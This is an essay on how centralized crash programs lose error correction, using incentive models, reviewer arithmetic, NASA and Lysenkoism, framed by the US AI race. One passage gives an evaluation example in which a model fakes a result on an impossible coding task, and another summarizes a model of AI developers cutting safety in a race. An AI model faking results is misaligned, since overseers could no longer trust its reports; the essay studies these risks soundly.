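# How Centralized Mobilization of Science Has Suppressed Error Correction, and What That Means for AI Safety

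## What error correction is and how a crash program can lose it

Error correction in a research program is the process by which the people running it discover their mistakes and change course. Governments have repeatedly mobilized scientists and engineers to reach a goal fast in war, farming, industry and space. Historians, political scientists and engineers have studied whether political pressure for speed makes people in such programs worse at noticing their own mistakes and, if so, what prevents that.

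In centralized mobilization, a state directs people, money and research toward one goal chosen by its leaders. A crash program is a project run at high cost and risk to reach a goal by an early date. The two often occur together, as they did in the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs. But a company can run a crash program without government backing, and a ministry can direct a whole science for decades without a deadline.

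Rushed and slow programs both make mistakes. *Errors in organizations* (2016) traces mistakes to individual slips, miscommunication, self-interest or corruption, and conflicts of interest between units, which occur in both kinds of program. In *The arrogance of optimism* (1988), the political scientists Landau and Chisholm called proneness to error the most important fact anyone can know about an organization. Programs differ in how long a mistake survives and how much people build on it in the meantime.

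### How a project buys time

In *Parallel R&D Paths Revisited*, the economist Scherer (2011) reviewed half a century of work on the trade-off between speed and cost in research, which began with American weapons projects. Managers can save time in three ways. They can assign more talented people, with diminishing returns. They can overlap their tests, starting a later step before an earlier one has yielded everything useful to it. Or they can pursue several approaches at once, so that at least one works as early as possible.

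All three usually cost money, but they affect error correction differently. When tests overlap, information is lost, because the later step rests on a guess about what the earlier one will show. Landau and Chisholm give a small example from the Space Shuttle program. NASA began bonding heat-protection tiles to the shuttle before anyone had tested them for vibration and temperature. Soon half of the bonding crew was applying tiles while the other half pulled them off.

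Parallel approaches can have the opposite effect. Scherer retells an example that the economist Richard Nelson published in 1961. An air force wants a new fighter and does not know which design will turn out well. A prototype costs $10 million and takes 20 months. With probability 0.4, tests show that the design is good, and finishing it takes another $50 million and 20 months. With probability 0.6, they show that it is poor, and finishing it takes another $100 million and 50 months. With one prototype, the expected cost in millions of dollars is 10 + 0.4 × 50 + 0.6 × 100 = 90, and the expected time is 58 months. With two prototypes built at once, the chance that both are poor is only 0.36, so the expected cost falls to 20 + 0.64 × 50 + 0.36 × 100 = 88, and the expected time falls to 50.8 months.

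Each prototype beyond the second still saves time but raises the expected cost. If the air force would pay $1 million to save a month, three prototypes is the best number. Scherer added an option that Nelson had left out, which was to build one prototype, drop it if it is poor, and try again, up to three times. That costs only $80.4 million on average but takes 65.7 months.

So a project in a hurry can spend more money to go faster and still keep its tests. But the arithmetic assumes that somebody will report honestly when a prototype is poor and that the managers will be willing to drop it. That assumption matters a great deal in the history of crash programs.

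### The four parts of error correction

Dissent is open disagreement with a program's claims or decisions by someone inside it or qualified to judge it. For example, a junior engineer on a footbridge project dissents by telling the lead designer that the assumed load is too low for a crowd leaving a stadium. Dissent is the cheapest form of correction because it can come before anyone has poured concrete. The dissenter may be wrong, so dissent is most useful where a calculation or a trial can settle the matter.

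Testing means putting a design or a claim in conditions where it could fail. A boiler maker fills a new boiler with cold water and raises the pressure above the working level before anyone lights a fire, so that a weak seam leaks instead of exploding. American military electronics failed so often after the Second World War that in 1952 the government set up an advisory group on reliability. As Landau and Chisholm describe it, the group wanted to run new equipment for several thousand hours through heat, cold and vibration to make it fail, and to remove the weaknesses before production began. The timing of a test matters as much as its severity. NASA assembled the shuttle's whole main engine before testing its components separately, so engineers had to trace each malfunction laboriously to its source, and every failed part put an entire engine at risk.

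A safety report is a record of a hazard, failed test or accident, passed to people who can act on it. For example, a mechanic might find broken strands in an elevator cable, write down the model and date, and send the note to the manufacturer, which can then check cables of the same model in other buildings. The note would not count as a safety report if the mechanic never sent it.

Stop authority is the power to halt a test, launch or training run without the program director's consent. On a well-run building site, the crane operator obeys a stop signal from anyone, including the newest laborer. This rule causes some needless stops, but it means no one has to find the site manager while a load is swinging.

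Gates and independent reviewers connect these parts. A gate is a point that a program may not pass until it meets conditions written in advance. For example, a boiler may not be fired until it has held pressure for a fixed time. Writing the conditions beforehand makes it harder for people under pressure to reinterpret a bad result. An independent reviewer checks the work and does not depend on the people under review for pay, position or assignments. Such reviewers are central to what Landau and Chisholm call institutionalizing disappointment, in which an organization assumes that any plan may contain a serious error and assigns disinterested experts to look for it.

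Each part can fail while the others work. The boiler maker may run the pressure test properly but file the result where nobody reads it. Or the result may reach a foreman who understands it but has no power to keep the boiler out of service. An inquiry that finds "a failure of safety culture" therefore still has to establish whether nobody objected, nobody tested, nobody passed the result on, or nobody could stop the work.

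### Four pressures that often arrive together

A state program can have a deadline, central control, secrecy or punishment of critics without having the other three. Accounts of failed programs tend not to distinguish between the four, all of which may be present in a famous disaster.

Drug regulation shows that deadlines can weaken error correction even when nobody silences critics or runs a crash program. Carpenter, Chattopadhyay and colleagues (2012) studied approvals by the US Food and Drug Administration, which has to decide on applications by set dates. Decisions piled up just before the deadlines, and the drugs approved in those last days later had more safety problems, including market withdrawals and severe warnings. Difficult applications may take longest, so these drugs may have been riskier to begin with. *Internal Deadlines, Drug Approvals, and Safety Problems* (Cohen, Gurun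 and Li, 2021) presents evidence that is harder to explain that way. Approvals in many countries surge in December, at the ends of months and before major national holidays, although no explicit quota requires it. Drugs approved during these surges had significantly more adverse effects, including hospitalizations and deaths. A national holiday has no obvious connection with how dangerous a drug is, so the pattern fits reviewers who rush to finish pending applications and check them less carefully.

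Central control means that one authority sets the goal and distributes the money. The danger is that if that authority backs a wrong idea, no rival laboratory will be working on the right one. But the authority can also fund rival efforts itself, as the air force does in Nelson's example.

Secrecy limits who can check the work. A carmaker that hides a prototype from the press loses little, because its own test drivers still report every fault they find. Secrecy does more damage when it also keeps results from colleagues in the next building, or when the only people who understand a hazard are not allowed to read about it.

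Punishment suppresses criticism mostly because people anticipate it. Landau and Chisholm repeat a story from Tom Wicker of the *New York Times*, which reported during the Vietnam War that Buddhists had taken over the radio station in the city of Hue. Dean Rusk, the secretary of state, telephoned the American consul there, who denied it, and Rusk then denounced the report as a lie. Weeks later the consul admitted to Wicker that the report had been true. He had gathered from the way Rusk asked that Rusk did not want it to be true. The anecdote is third-hand, but it shows how little pressure it takes to suppress a true report. In Landau and Chisholm's account, the consul mentioned no threat, only how Rusk had asked.

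The Apollo program suggests that speed and central control do not by themselves suppress error correction. It had a public deadline, a single agency in charge and a president's prestige behind it. According to Landau and Chisholm, NASA nevertheless ran it pessimistically in the 1960s, with parallel designs, independent tests, backups for critical components, and a unit outside the chain of command that reviewed every critical decision, including launches. These checks did not prevent a fire on the ground in 1967 that killed three astronauts. NASA's head, James Webb, acknowledged the agency's error, blamed poor information from the field and changed the management.

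In the same account, NASA gave up much of this protection for the shuttle, and a main reason was money. Managers wanted to avoid the attention that cost overruns attract, so they cut testing and backups. One engineer described the method as designing everything to cost and then praying. Landau and Chisholm were writing after the loss of the shuttle Challenger in 1986 and wanted a contrast, so they may have somewhat idealized Apollo. Still, the comparison does not fit well with a simple theory that haste causes agencies to drop their checks, since NASA kept them during Apollo, a crash program, and gave up many of them on the shuttle, when it was under pressure to save money.

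For each historical case, we need to identify which pressure did the damage, because the remedy depends on it. A later deadline doesn't help a scientist who fears dismissal, and legal protection for critics does little for a reviewer who has one afternoon to read a file.

### What different kinds of evidence can show

Theory can explain why, and under what conditions, a sensible subordinate would hide bad news from a superior, but it cannot establish how often this happens. Archives are the main source for cases such as Trofim Lysenko's hold over Soviet biology and China's backyard steel furnaces. They can show who knew what and when, and in what order events happened, but they are less useful for proving that the outcome would have been different without the pressure.

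Statistical studies, such as the work on drug approvals, compare many places or decisions. They can reveal a pattern, though an unmeasured difference may explain it. Accident inquiries, such as those into the loss of Challenger and the Soviet rocket explosion known as the Nedelin disaster, reconstruct a few days in great detail. They are vulnerable to hindsight, because after an explosion the one warning that proved right stands out from all those that did not.

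Experiments come closest to isolating a cause, because the researcher decides who faces the pressure. But their subjects usually risk very little by speaking up, so the results may not apply to an engineer whose career is at stake. A single good example of a crash program that kept its checks is enough to show that speed and error correction can coexist, though not that they usually do.

### The selection problem

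People remember disasters and forget the rushed program that delivered an adequate radar set on time. Suppose that 100 programs are rushed and 100 are not, and that ten of each end in catastrophe, so haste makes no difference. A historian who collects catastrophes and looks only for haste will still find ten rushed programs, each with a persuasive story about an ignored warning.

Geddes (1990), in *How the Cases You Choose Affect the Answers You Get*, showed that studying only successes can mislead. Many scholars had studied a few fast-growing economies, most often Taiwan, South Korea, Singapore, Brazil and Mexico. Governments in all five tightly controlled workers and unions, and the scholars concluded that repressing labor helps growth. Geddes scored developing countries from 1 to 4 on labor repression and compared the scores with growth in income per person between 1960 and 1982. Among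 a group of East Asian countries, repression accounted for 56 percent of the variation in growth. In a much wider sample that included slow growers, it accounted for 7 percent, and more repression went with slightly slower growth. Repression was just as common where growth had failed. Geddes did not claim to have disproved the theory, since a test with more variables might still find some effect, but the evidence that had made it look obvious did not hold up in the wider sample.

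Someone who studies only explosions will underrate crash programs, but the same bias can also make people overrate them if they study only the successes. Politicians who want a large research effort like to cite the Manhattan Project and Apollo. The Congressional Research Service's *The Manhattan Project, the Apollo Program, and Federal Energy Technology R&D Programs* (2008) puts their costs, in 2007 dollars, at about $21 billion over five fiscal years and $96 billion over fourteen. It compares them with the federal energy research of the 1970s, which observers have generally judged less successful and which politicians seldom mention.

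Choosing cases at random would not solve this. Seawright and Gerring (2008), in *Case Selection Techniques in Case Study Research*, warn that a very small random sample can easily misrepresent the whole, and that researchers with only a handful of cases should choose them deliberately. For crash programs, that means including rushed programs that went well and unhurried or private ones that failed. The choice of comparison also needs defending, because Soviet biology looks different when compared with Soviet physics than when compared with American biology. *Insights and Pitfalls*, an article on selection bias in qualitative research, treats the appropriate frame of comparison as crucial to judging whether a study is biased.

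The historical record is also distorted in the other direction, because a program that thoroughly suppresses its safety reports leaves few for historians to find. Some failures of error correction may therefore pass for successes. Failures alone cannot establish that speed makes a program overlook its errors, but researchers can learn from them how a warning got lost and look for the same pattern in the programs that went well.

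### Why the question now concerns AI

The White House's *America's Super Intelligence Initiatives* describes the United States as "in a race" for advanced AI. As early as 2024, a congressional commission proposed a "Manhattan Project-like program" to win it, as *The Manhattan Project Mindset* (Gibbons, 2026) recounts. A new federal task force must keep the country in the lead, according to Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026). One of its leaders will also build the system AI companies will use to warn the government of breaches and other failures, according to *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026).

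A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Developers produce one in a training run, a long and expensive computation that adjusts the model's internal numbers until it performs well on vast amounts of text and on practice tasks. Many developers aim to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), which is AI that matches or exceeds people at nearly all intellectual tasks.

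Alignment is the work of making an AI system pursue what its developers and users intend. It is a problem because the system's behavior comes from training, and engineers can't confirm it by reading the code as they could if they had written it line by line. An evaluation is a structured test of what an AI model can do or how it behaves. For example, a tester might give a model a programming task that has no honest solution and record whether it reports that it could not complete the task or fakes a result. In error correction, an evaluation serves as the test, and its result becomes a safety report only when it reaches someone who can act on it.

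## Theory: why bad news fails to reach the top

No one had threatened the consul in Hue when he gave Dean Rusk a false answer. Economists have tried to explain such answers without assuming that the subordinate is a coward or the superior a tyrant. They mostly use principal-agent models, in which a boss (the principal) pays someone (the agent) for work that the boss can't fully observe.

### Guessing what the boss thinks

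Prendergast (1993), in *A Theory of "Yes Men"*, studied firms that have to rely on a supervisor's opinion to judge a worker. The economist Robin Hanson explains the basic model in *Why Yes Men*. A boss needs to know some quantity, such as the best value for a design parameter. An employee can investigate it, and harder work gives a more accurate answer. The boss has a rough estimate of his own. If nobody will ever learn the true value, the boss can reward effort only by checking how close the employee's answer comes to his estimate. This encourages work, because a lazy employee's answer will usually be further from the estimate, but it also gives the employee an incentive to find out what the boss thinks.

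Suppose an engineer calculates that a reactor will take 20 months to build, with a typical error of three months. The director has his own estimate, with a typical error of four months. The engineer has heard a rumor that the director's estimate is 10 months, and the rumor has a typical error of five months. If her bonus shrinks with the square of the gap between her report and the director's estimate, she earns the most by reporting her best guess at that estimate. Her calculation predicts it with a typical error of √(3² + 4²) = 5 months, the same as the rumor's, so she gives the two equal weight and reports 15 months. If the rumor's typical error were half as large, she would give it four times the weight of her own calculation and report 12 months. If the director had announced his estimate publicly, she would report the same number.

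A firm can protect honesty by dropping incentive pay, although employees then put in somewhat less effort. Prendergast showed that this is sometimes the firm's best choice. The desire to conform also tends to make decisions more centralized.

Hanson objected that a boss who understood the model would hide his opinion until the last moment, yet most bosses who have yes-men make their views plain. His explanation is that a manager whose staff disagree with him looks incompetent to his own bosses, so he lets the staff know what to think while appearing to welcome other opinions.

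Two other objections concern how hard the problem is to avoid. Ewerhart and Schmitz (2000), in *"Yes Men," Integrity, and the Optimal Design of Incentive Contracts*, proved that a well-designed contract can secure both full effort and truthful reports, so the two need not conflict. But few officials work under contracts designed that carefully. Block (2001), in *Comment on Canice Prendergast's A Theory of "Yes Men"*, argued that firms full of yes-men lose money and tend to go bankrupt, while governments get little such feedback. That difference is real, but market feedback can be slow. At the bank Wells Fargo, as Holmstrom (2018) recounts, strong bonuses led some managers to sell phony accounts. Bankruptcy also comes too late as a correction where the first serious mistake could kill people.

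Advisers may mislead a boss even when they want nearly the same things. In *Pandering to Persuade* (Che, Dessein and Kartik, 2013), an adviser knows how good several projects are and shares the boss's preferences, except that he doesn't care what the boss would gain by rejecting them all. He sometimes recommends a project that looks better to the boss over one he knows is better, which leaves both worse off. Similarly, a laboratory head who fears that a minister will cancel everything might propose a familiar engine instead of a better but unfamiliar one.

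### Why a warning has to pay

In *Is no news bad news?*, Levitt and Snyder (1997) asked what a boss must pay to hear early that a project is failing. In their model, the boss offers a contract, and the project leader then decides how hard to work. The leader privately learns the project's chance of success and reports it, truthfully or not. The boss then cancels the project or lets it run.

Suppose hard work raises the average chance of success from 0.4 to 0.6, and the leader would need $10,000 to make the extra work worthwhile. If the boss never cancels anything, a success bonus of 10,000 / (0.6 − 0.4) = $50,000 is just enough. Then the leader learns the chance of success is only 0.1. If she says nothing, she can expect 0.1 × 50,000 = $5,000. If a warning means cancellation, she will give one only if a canceled project pays her at least that much. So the best contract pays most for success,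 less for a failure she warned about, and least for a failure she gave no warning of.

Paying employees for warnings weakens their incentive to work, because those who slack off can still be paid for reporting that a project is failing. Canceling the project also destroys evidence, since nobody will know whether it would have succeeded. The boss therefore has to offer a larger bonus for success to keep people working, and then has to pay more for warnings too. Levitt and Snyder concluded that the boss does best by promising to let some losing projects run. If employees wouldn't believe that promise, the boss may do better not to ask for warnings at all.

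If a crash program makes the reward for success ten times larger, it must make the reward for an honest warning ten times larger too, and a program that demotes people for bad news punishes warnings instead. Levitt and Snyder found that honest warnings need no extra reward if the boss responds in a way that doesn't affect the original project. Funding a second laboratory to try another design is such a response, and Nelson's arithmetic leaves out this advantage of parallel prototypes. But a safety warning usually calls for a halt, so it does need the extra reward. And while a boss might sensibly promise to let a project continue even when it will probably lose money, that promise would be reckless for a project that might explode.

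### Work that nobody measures

Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, considered an agent with two tasks, only one of which the boss can measure. The agent can move attention freely between them and is happy to do a certain amount of work for a fixed wage, but finds each hour beyond that a burden.

Suppose an engineer is willing to work 40 hours a week for her salary. The value of her week is the hours she spends on production multiplied by the hours she spends on safety. On a fixed salary she doesn't mind how she divides her time, so she follows instructions and splits it evenly, producing 20 × 20 = 400 units of value. Then her boss adds a bonus for production. She now works 50 hours, all on production, and produces 50 × 0 = 0. Holmstrom and Milgrom proved more generally that if the unmeasured task is essential and competes with the measured one for attention,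 the best contract has no bonus.

Holmstrom and Milgrom's main example was about deadlines. Contracts for remodeling a home seldom reward finishing on time, although delays are common and make homeowners miserable, while contracts for commercial buildings often do. Their explanation was that commercial buyers can specify and monitor quality, so the builder can't meet the deadline by doing sloppy work. Homeowners usually can't do this, so a penalty for lateness would lead the builder to hurry and neglect everything else. By this reasoning, a deadline is fairly safe in a program with thorough testing but dangerous without it.

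The result holds only if the two tasks compete. If an engineer who puts sensors on an engine to help improve its thrust also learns where it overheats, a reward for thrust will improve safety too. When tasks compete, Holmstrom and Milgrom recommended putting the easily measured ones in one job and the rest in another. This supports giving safety inspectors fixed pay and no share in the bonus for an early launch.

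### Five layers

So far there has been only one subordinate. Suppose instead that a technician's warning has to pass through five people to reach a minister, and that each passes it on with probability 0.8. The chance that it arrives is 0.8⁵, or about 33 percent, even though each person passes on most of the warnings they receive.

A second chain of five equally reluctant people, independent of the first, raises the chance that a warning arrives to 1 − 0.67 × 0.67, or 55 percent. A single chain would do slightly better, at 59 percent, if each person passed on warnings with probability 0.9 instead of 0.8. If everyone stays at 0.8 but the second route has only one person in it, the chance is 87 percent. Adding more five-person chains helps slowly, since it takes eight of them to get above 95 percent. Sah (1991) notes that engineers can in theory build a perfectly reliable system from unreliable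 parts, but only with an infinite number of parts and so at infinite cost.

All these gains require the routes to fail independently. Suppose everyone in both long chains watches for the same signs of what the minister wants to hear. A third of the time he seems open to bad news, and they all pass it on. The rest of the time, somebody in each chain holds the warning back. Each chain still delivers 33 percent of warnings, but both deliver the same ones, so the second adds nothing. If their failures are only partly linked, with a correlation of 0.5, together they deliver 44 percent. An inspectorate therefore adds little if the minister it reports on also decides its chief's next job.

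People can also fail together without anyone giving a signal. Bénabou's *Groupthink* models people whose present happiness depends partly on what they expect to happen. When colleagues ignore a danger, everyone's prospects get worse, so the truth becomes more painful to face and each person has more reason to ignore it too. Denial spreads this way when it harms others, but is self-limiting when it benefits them.

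### Who can say yes and who can say no

More channels also carry more false alarms, so someone has to judge what arrives. Sah and Stiglitz (1986), in *The Architecture of Economic Systems*, studied how the arrangement of fallible judges affects an organization's mistakes. They compared hierarchies, where a project needs approval at each level, with polyarchies, where any one of several judges can approve it.

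Suppose two reviewers each independently accept a good project with probability 0.8 and a bad one with probability 0.3. If both must agree, 0.8 × 0.8 = 64 percent of good projects and 0.3 × 0.3 = 9 percent of bad ones pass. If either can approve a project alone, it fails only when both reject it, so 1 − 0.2 × 0.2 = 96 percent of good projects and 1 − 0.7 × 0.7 = 51 percent of bad ones pass.

Which rule is better depends on how bad each mistake is. Suppose 10 out of 100 research ideas are good, and a good idea gains 20 units while a bad one loses 1. Now suppose 90 out of 100 proposed tests of a dangerous machine are safe, and a safe test gains 1 unit while an unsafe one loses 20.

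| Rule | Good projects that pass | Bad projects that pass | Net value of 100 research ideas | Net value of 100 dangerous tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both must agree | 64% | 9% | 120 | 40 |
| One reviewer decides | 80% | 30% | 133 | 12 |
| Either can approve | 96% | 51% | 146 | −16 |

A scientist with an odd idea should be able to try several sponsors, while a dangerous step should need several people's consent. A program can do both, but a badly designed central program does neither because a single office funds ideas and a single director approves tests.

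Vetoes have diminishing returns, though. A third reviewer with a veto would raise the value of the dangerous tests only from 39.6 to 40.7, before counting the reviewer's pay or the delay. Sah and Stiglitz (1988), in *Committees, Hierarchies and Polyarchies*, worked out the best number of judges when each evaluation costs something. The figures also depend on the reviewers judging independently. If the second reviewer always approves what the first has approved, the share of unsafe tests that pass returns to 30 percent.

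In *Managerial quality in centralized versus decentralized economic systems* (1986), Sah and Stiglitz found that the quality of managers varies more over time when appointments are centralized, because a more capable leader chooses more capable subordinates throughout the system. This would make central programs more variable without making them worse on average, and might help explain why people can cite both triumphs and disasters.

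### Polanyi, Bernal and planned science

British scientists also disagreed from the 1930s on about who should choose research projects. In *The Social Function of Science*, the physicist Bernal (1938) argued that science provides both the means to satisfy people's material needs and the ideas for understanding and coordinating those needs. He concluded that society should organize research for that purpose. The war strengthened his case. At a crowded London conference in January 1943, he said wartime organization had taught scientists for the first time how to work quickly and effectively.

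Other advocates of coordination had a narrower complaint. In a 1945 memorandum, Britain's University Grants Committee worried that universities were filling posts according to fashion, so some important subjects got less attention than less important ones. A planner could pay for the neglected work, which might include the dull task of repeating other people's experiments.

The chemist and philosopher Polanyi (1962), in *The Republic of Science*, compared research to a jigsaw puzzle that helpers must finish as fast as possible. If they divide the pieces and work alone, they will fit almost none together. They do better working in sight of one another, because each can respond whenever someone adds a piece. A single director would limit the group to what one person can see. Polanyi concluded that central direction would bring science "virtually to a standstill", since scientists coordinate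 by responding to one another's published results.

Polanyi also argued that planners can't foresee what research will be useful for. In January 1945 he and the philosopher Bertrand Russell were asked on a BBC program about technical uses of Einstein's theory of relativity. Neither could think of any, and a few months later the first atomic bomb exploded. This is a good argument against choosing basic research for its expected uses, but a weaker one against crash programs, because a central program built the bomb once the physics was known. Polanyi excluded most applied work in government and industry from his argument, and he accepted that in emergencies scientists may willingly turn to public tasks.

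Polanyi's republic of science has its own authorities, the journals and universities, which reject work that seems implausible. He admitted that they sometimes suppress good ideas for a time, but thought the risk worth taking to keep out cranks. Hartl (2012), in *Michael Polanyi on Freedom of Science*, takes his warnings seriously but would moderate his main conclusions. For judging crash programs, the most useful part of Polanyi's argument may be its condition that scientists can see one another's work. A secret program would fail that condition even if it had many independent laboratories, while an open one with a single sponsor might largely meet it.

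### When rivals cut safety

Decentralization looks worse when the danger comes from rushing to win. In *Racing to the Precipice*, Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013) modeled *n* teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability drawn at random between 0 and µ and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 and 1. Its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability *s* and causes a disaster otherwise. A success is worth 1 to the winner and 1 − *e* to every other team, where *e* is the enmity between teams. A disaster is worth 0 to everyone.

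Suppose no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. A team that cuts its safety by a small amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/µ, and winning rather than losing to a rival is worth *s* × *e*. But the team would have won anyway with probability 1/*n*, and in those cases the cut adds ε to the risk of disaster. The gain and the loss balance when *s* = µ/(*en*). This is a Nash equilibrium, meaning that no team can do better by changing only its own choice. If µ/(*en*) exceeds 1, the equilibrium is full safety.

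With µ = 1 and full enmity (*e* = 1), the risk of disaster is 50 percent for two teams and 80 percent for five. Halving the enmity eliminates the risk for two teams and reduces it to 60 percent for five. At full enmity, the risks rise to 67 and 83 percent if every team knows its own capability, whether or not it also knows the others'. This result conflicts with Polanyi's jigsaw, in which the work goes well because everyone can see the others' progress.

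Extra teams can lower the risk. If each team knows only its own capability, enmity is 0.5, and skill matters much more than corner-cutting (µ = 5), the risk is 3 percent with two teams and about 1.3 percent with five. Only weak teams cut corners in that case, and a weak team is less likely to win when it has more competitors.

The reviewers' arithmetic suggests that having several developers is dangerous even if they aren't racing. If five independent developers would each wrongly approve an unsafe system with probability 0.3, the chance that at least one does so is 1 − 0.7⁵, or 83 percent. Together they form a polyarchy, in which any one developer's approval is enough, although the decision calls for several parties who can each veto it.

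Armstrong and colleagues therefore favored merging teams and building trust between them. Their reasoning is probably the best theoretical argument for a central program, but it has two gaps. Merging one country's teams leaves its foreign rivals in the race. Also, each team in the model knows exactly how safe its own system is, but a large merged program may have five layers between its engineers and its director. If two-thirds of warnings get lost on the way up, a director who wants full safety may still not get it.

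### What the models predict and what they can't settle

The models predict that reports will be least reliable where everyone knows the leader's opinion, success brings large rewards, and the true answer will take years to emerge. They also predict that inspectors help much less if they depend on the people they inspect. The models' assumptions fit a company with a revered founder, generous stock options and an announced launch date as well as they fit a government ministry.

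The size of these effects has to be measured. The 0.8 in the five-layer example is arbitrary, and with 0.95, 77 percent of warnings would reach the top. *The Provision of Incentives in Firms* (Prendergast 1999), a survey of the field, found considerable evidence that people respond to performance pay, but less evidence that real contracts follow the theory, and little progress in distinguishing between plausible theories. Statistical studies of false reporting and experiments with auditors can supply some of the missing numbers. The models also treat silence as a calculation about rewards, so they do little to explain the behavior of a scientist who expects prison for dissent, or one who speaks up anyway.

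## Lysenkoism: how Soviet biology lost the ability to test a claim

The agronomist Trofim Lysenko, who rejected genetics and promised enormous harvests, dominated Soviet biology from the late 1930s until 1964. Some biologists disagreed with him even though they risked dismissal, prison or death under Joseph Stalin. Lysenko had first become famous for a technique that had some scientific basis, and experts had asked for thorough trials before farmers adopted it.

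### Vernalization and the missing trial

Winter wheat needs a period of cold to flower, so farmers sow it in autumn, but a harsh winter can kill it. In the late 1920s Lysenko began moistening and chilling the seed, then sowing it in spring, a treatment known in English as vernalization. *Lysenkoism Against Genetics* (Borinskaya, Ermolaev and Kolchinsky, 2019) points out that researchers in the United States, Russia and Germany had already studied the effect without seeing it raise yields. Lysenko's early experiments nevertheless fitted the plant physiology of the time, according to *Why dogma into science won't go* (Times Higher Education, 2005).

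Lysenko made two larger claims, that vernalization would greatly increase harvests and that it changed a plant's heredity, so that winter wheat could permanently become spring wheat. Geneticists already knew that the claim about heredity was false. To test the claim about harvests, someone had to sow treated and untreated seed side by side on many farms and weigh both harvests.

The trials had to be careful because the effect was so small. *Revelations in Science*, by the journalist Burda, recounts that the plant breeder Petr Konstantinov analyzed extensive yield data in 1935 and found a gain of 4 kg per hectare, while Lysenko claimed about 20 times as much. Ordinary wheat yields in the 1940s were 700 to 800 kg per hectare. On a yield of 750 kg, Konstantinov's gain is about half a percent and Lysenko's claimed gain is about 11 percent. Two neighboring fields can differ by more than that because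 of soil or drainage, so a farmer who happened to treat the better field could honestly report a success.

In a Soviet farming newspaper on November 11, 1929, the specialists Petr Lisitsyn, Nikolai Tulaikov, Andrei Sapegin and Nikolai Maksimov called vernalization promising and advised comprehensive testing before farms used it widely. In 1931 the state ordered farms to use it immediately.

The government's own policies had damaged farming, and the resulting hunger made officials eager for anything that promised quick results. Stalin had forced peasants into collective farms and seized their grain, and about 6 million people died of famine in 1932–1933. Vernalization did not cause the famine, because farms had barely begun to use it by then.

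They also set deadlines for plant breeders. Breeding a new variety had normally taken 10 to 12 years, but a 1931 decree allowed only four or five, the biologist and historian Zhores Medvedev explains in *Stalin och Lysenko* (2003). The new wheat was to have high yields and plenty of protein, and to withstand cold, drought and disease. Medvedev writes that most geneticists thought these targets absurd. According to Borinskaya and colleagues, however, geneticists promised new varieties in four to five years, while Lysenko promised them in two to three. If both accounts are right, the geneticists had already shortened their estimate to fit the official deadline, much like the engineer in the yes-man model, and Lysenko still promised faster results.

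### How a failed method kept spreading

By 1935 vernalization had proved too laborious to be practical and sometimes harmful, because fewer of the treated seeds germinated. Burda adds that farms had to sow twice as much seed to make up for the damaged grains. A farm that normally sowed 100 kg per hectare would have needed an extra 100 kg per hectare, which is 25 times the gain that Konstantinov found.

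Even so, farms used vernalized seed on 2.1 million hectares in 1935 and on 14 million in 1940, more than an eighth of all cultivated land. These figures come from a popular article by Burda and may not be exact, but if they are roughly right, the treated area grew almost sevenfold after the evidence against the method was available.

Lysenko's methods made his claims hard to disprove. Memorial University's *TD Lysenko* describes him claiming yield increases of up to 15 percent without controlled experiments, and Medvedev writes that he often falsified his results. He also rejected statistics on principle, so he couldn't tell whether a higher yield came from better seed or from chance differences between fields. In the closing speech published as *Lysenko on the Situation in Biological Science* (1948), he complained that geneticists saw chance everywhere and turned biology into "bare statistics".

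When harvests disappointed, Lysenko blamed enemies for obstructing his work. Stalin, who was beginning his terror, found this explanation appealing. It also made Lysenko's method impossible to refute, since each failure was treated as evidence against his critics.

### What happened to the critics

Nikolai Vavilov, the Soviet Union's leading plant scientist, had collected seeds in about 50 countries and was the first president of the Lenin All-Union Academy of Agricultural Sciences. He initially helped Lysenko because he hoped vernalization would make plants from different parts of the world flower at the same time, so that breeders could cross them (deJong-Lambert and Krementsov, 2017, *The Lysenko Controversy as a Global Phenomenon, Volume 1*). The agriculture commissar also asked him to give Lysenko "full assistance". As late as the summer of 1935, Vavilov vigorously defended Lysenko in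 scientific debates.

In December 1936 geneticists and Lysenko's supporters argued for a week at the agricultural academy. The geneticists won more money for research. But Lysenko had linked their field to eugenics and fascism, and the Politburo, the Communist Party's highest office, postponed the international genetics congress planned for Moscow. The congress eventually met in Edinburgh, but the Soviet government forbade its delegation to attend. Indiana University Libraries recount that the organizers left an empty chair on the platform for Vavilov, their elected chairman.

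In April 1937, Lysenko complained that the leaders of the agricultural academy gave his work too little support. Soon afterward the state shot the academy's president, Aleksandr Muralov, and his two deputies. Between 1936 and 1938, the state shot 12 of the academy's 52 members on false charges. Tulaikov, one of the four specialists who had asked for trials in 1929, also died after his arrest. Stalin's purge killed people throughout Soviet society, so Lysenko can't be held responsible for all of these deaths. But he was publicly accusing geneticists of obstruction while the police were making arrests, and he became the academy's president in 1938.

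Open debate continued even then. The two sides met again in October 1939, with party philosophers as judges. The philosophers rebuked Lysenko for using his official powers against opponents but endorsed his view that genetics was impractical.

Four months earlier, Lysenko and his chief ideologist, Isaak Prezent, had complained to the head of government that Vavilov's public statements were anti-Soviet. In the summer of 1940 officials sent Vavilov to western Ukraine to collect plants, and police arrested him there in August with almost no witnesses. A court sentenced him to death in 1941, and the authorities later reduced the sentence to 20 years in prison. He starved to death in a Saratov prison in January 1943. At least ten other leading researchers at his plant institute were shot or died in prison after police arrested them. Another 12 spent many years in prison or exile, and the institute's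 new head dismissed more than 26.

By the end of 1940, Lysenko and his allies ran nearly every major center of genetics and plant breeding, so anyone at those centers who wanted to check his claims worked for him or one of his allies.

### August 1948

After the Second World War, Soviet geneticists tried to recover their position. They asked British and American colleagues to criticize Lysenko's theories in print, and Soviet biologists complained about him in letters to the party. When the Cold War began, the foreign support that had helped the geneticists made them suspect.

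Meanwhile Lysenko was working on a new promise, based on a branched wheat with unusually large ears. Stalin had given him the seed in December 1946. Lysenko reported on the first harvest in October 1947, and the results were bad. The wheat yielded 500 kg per hectare in Odessa, half the regional average. Frost destroyed the crop in Omsk, and yields near Moscow ranged from 400 to 3,000 kg per hectare.

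Stalin received the bad news and answered within four days, blaming Lysenko's choice of regions and promising government support. He added that Ivan Michurin's approach to biology was the only scientific one. Michurin was a dead fruit breeder whose name Lysenko had borrowed for his own doctrine, Michurinism. Lysenko then promised 15,000 kg per hectare according to Borinskaya and colleagues, or 10,000 according to Medvedev. Even the lower figure was more than 12 times an ordinary yield. The larger sowing of 1948 also failed, and the newspapers did not report it.

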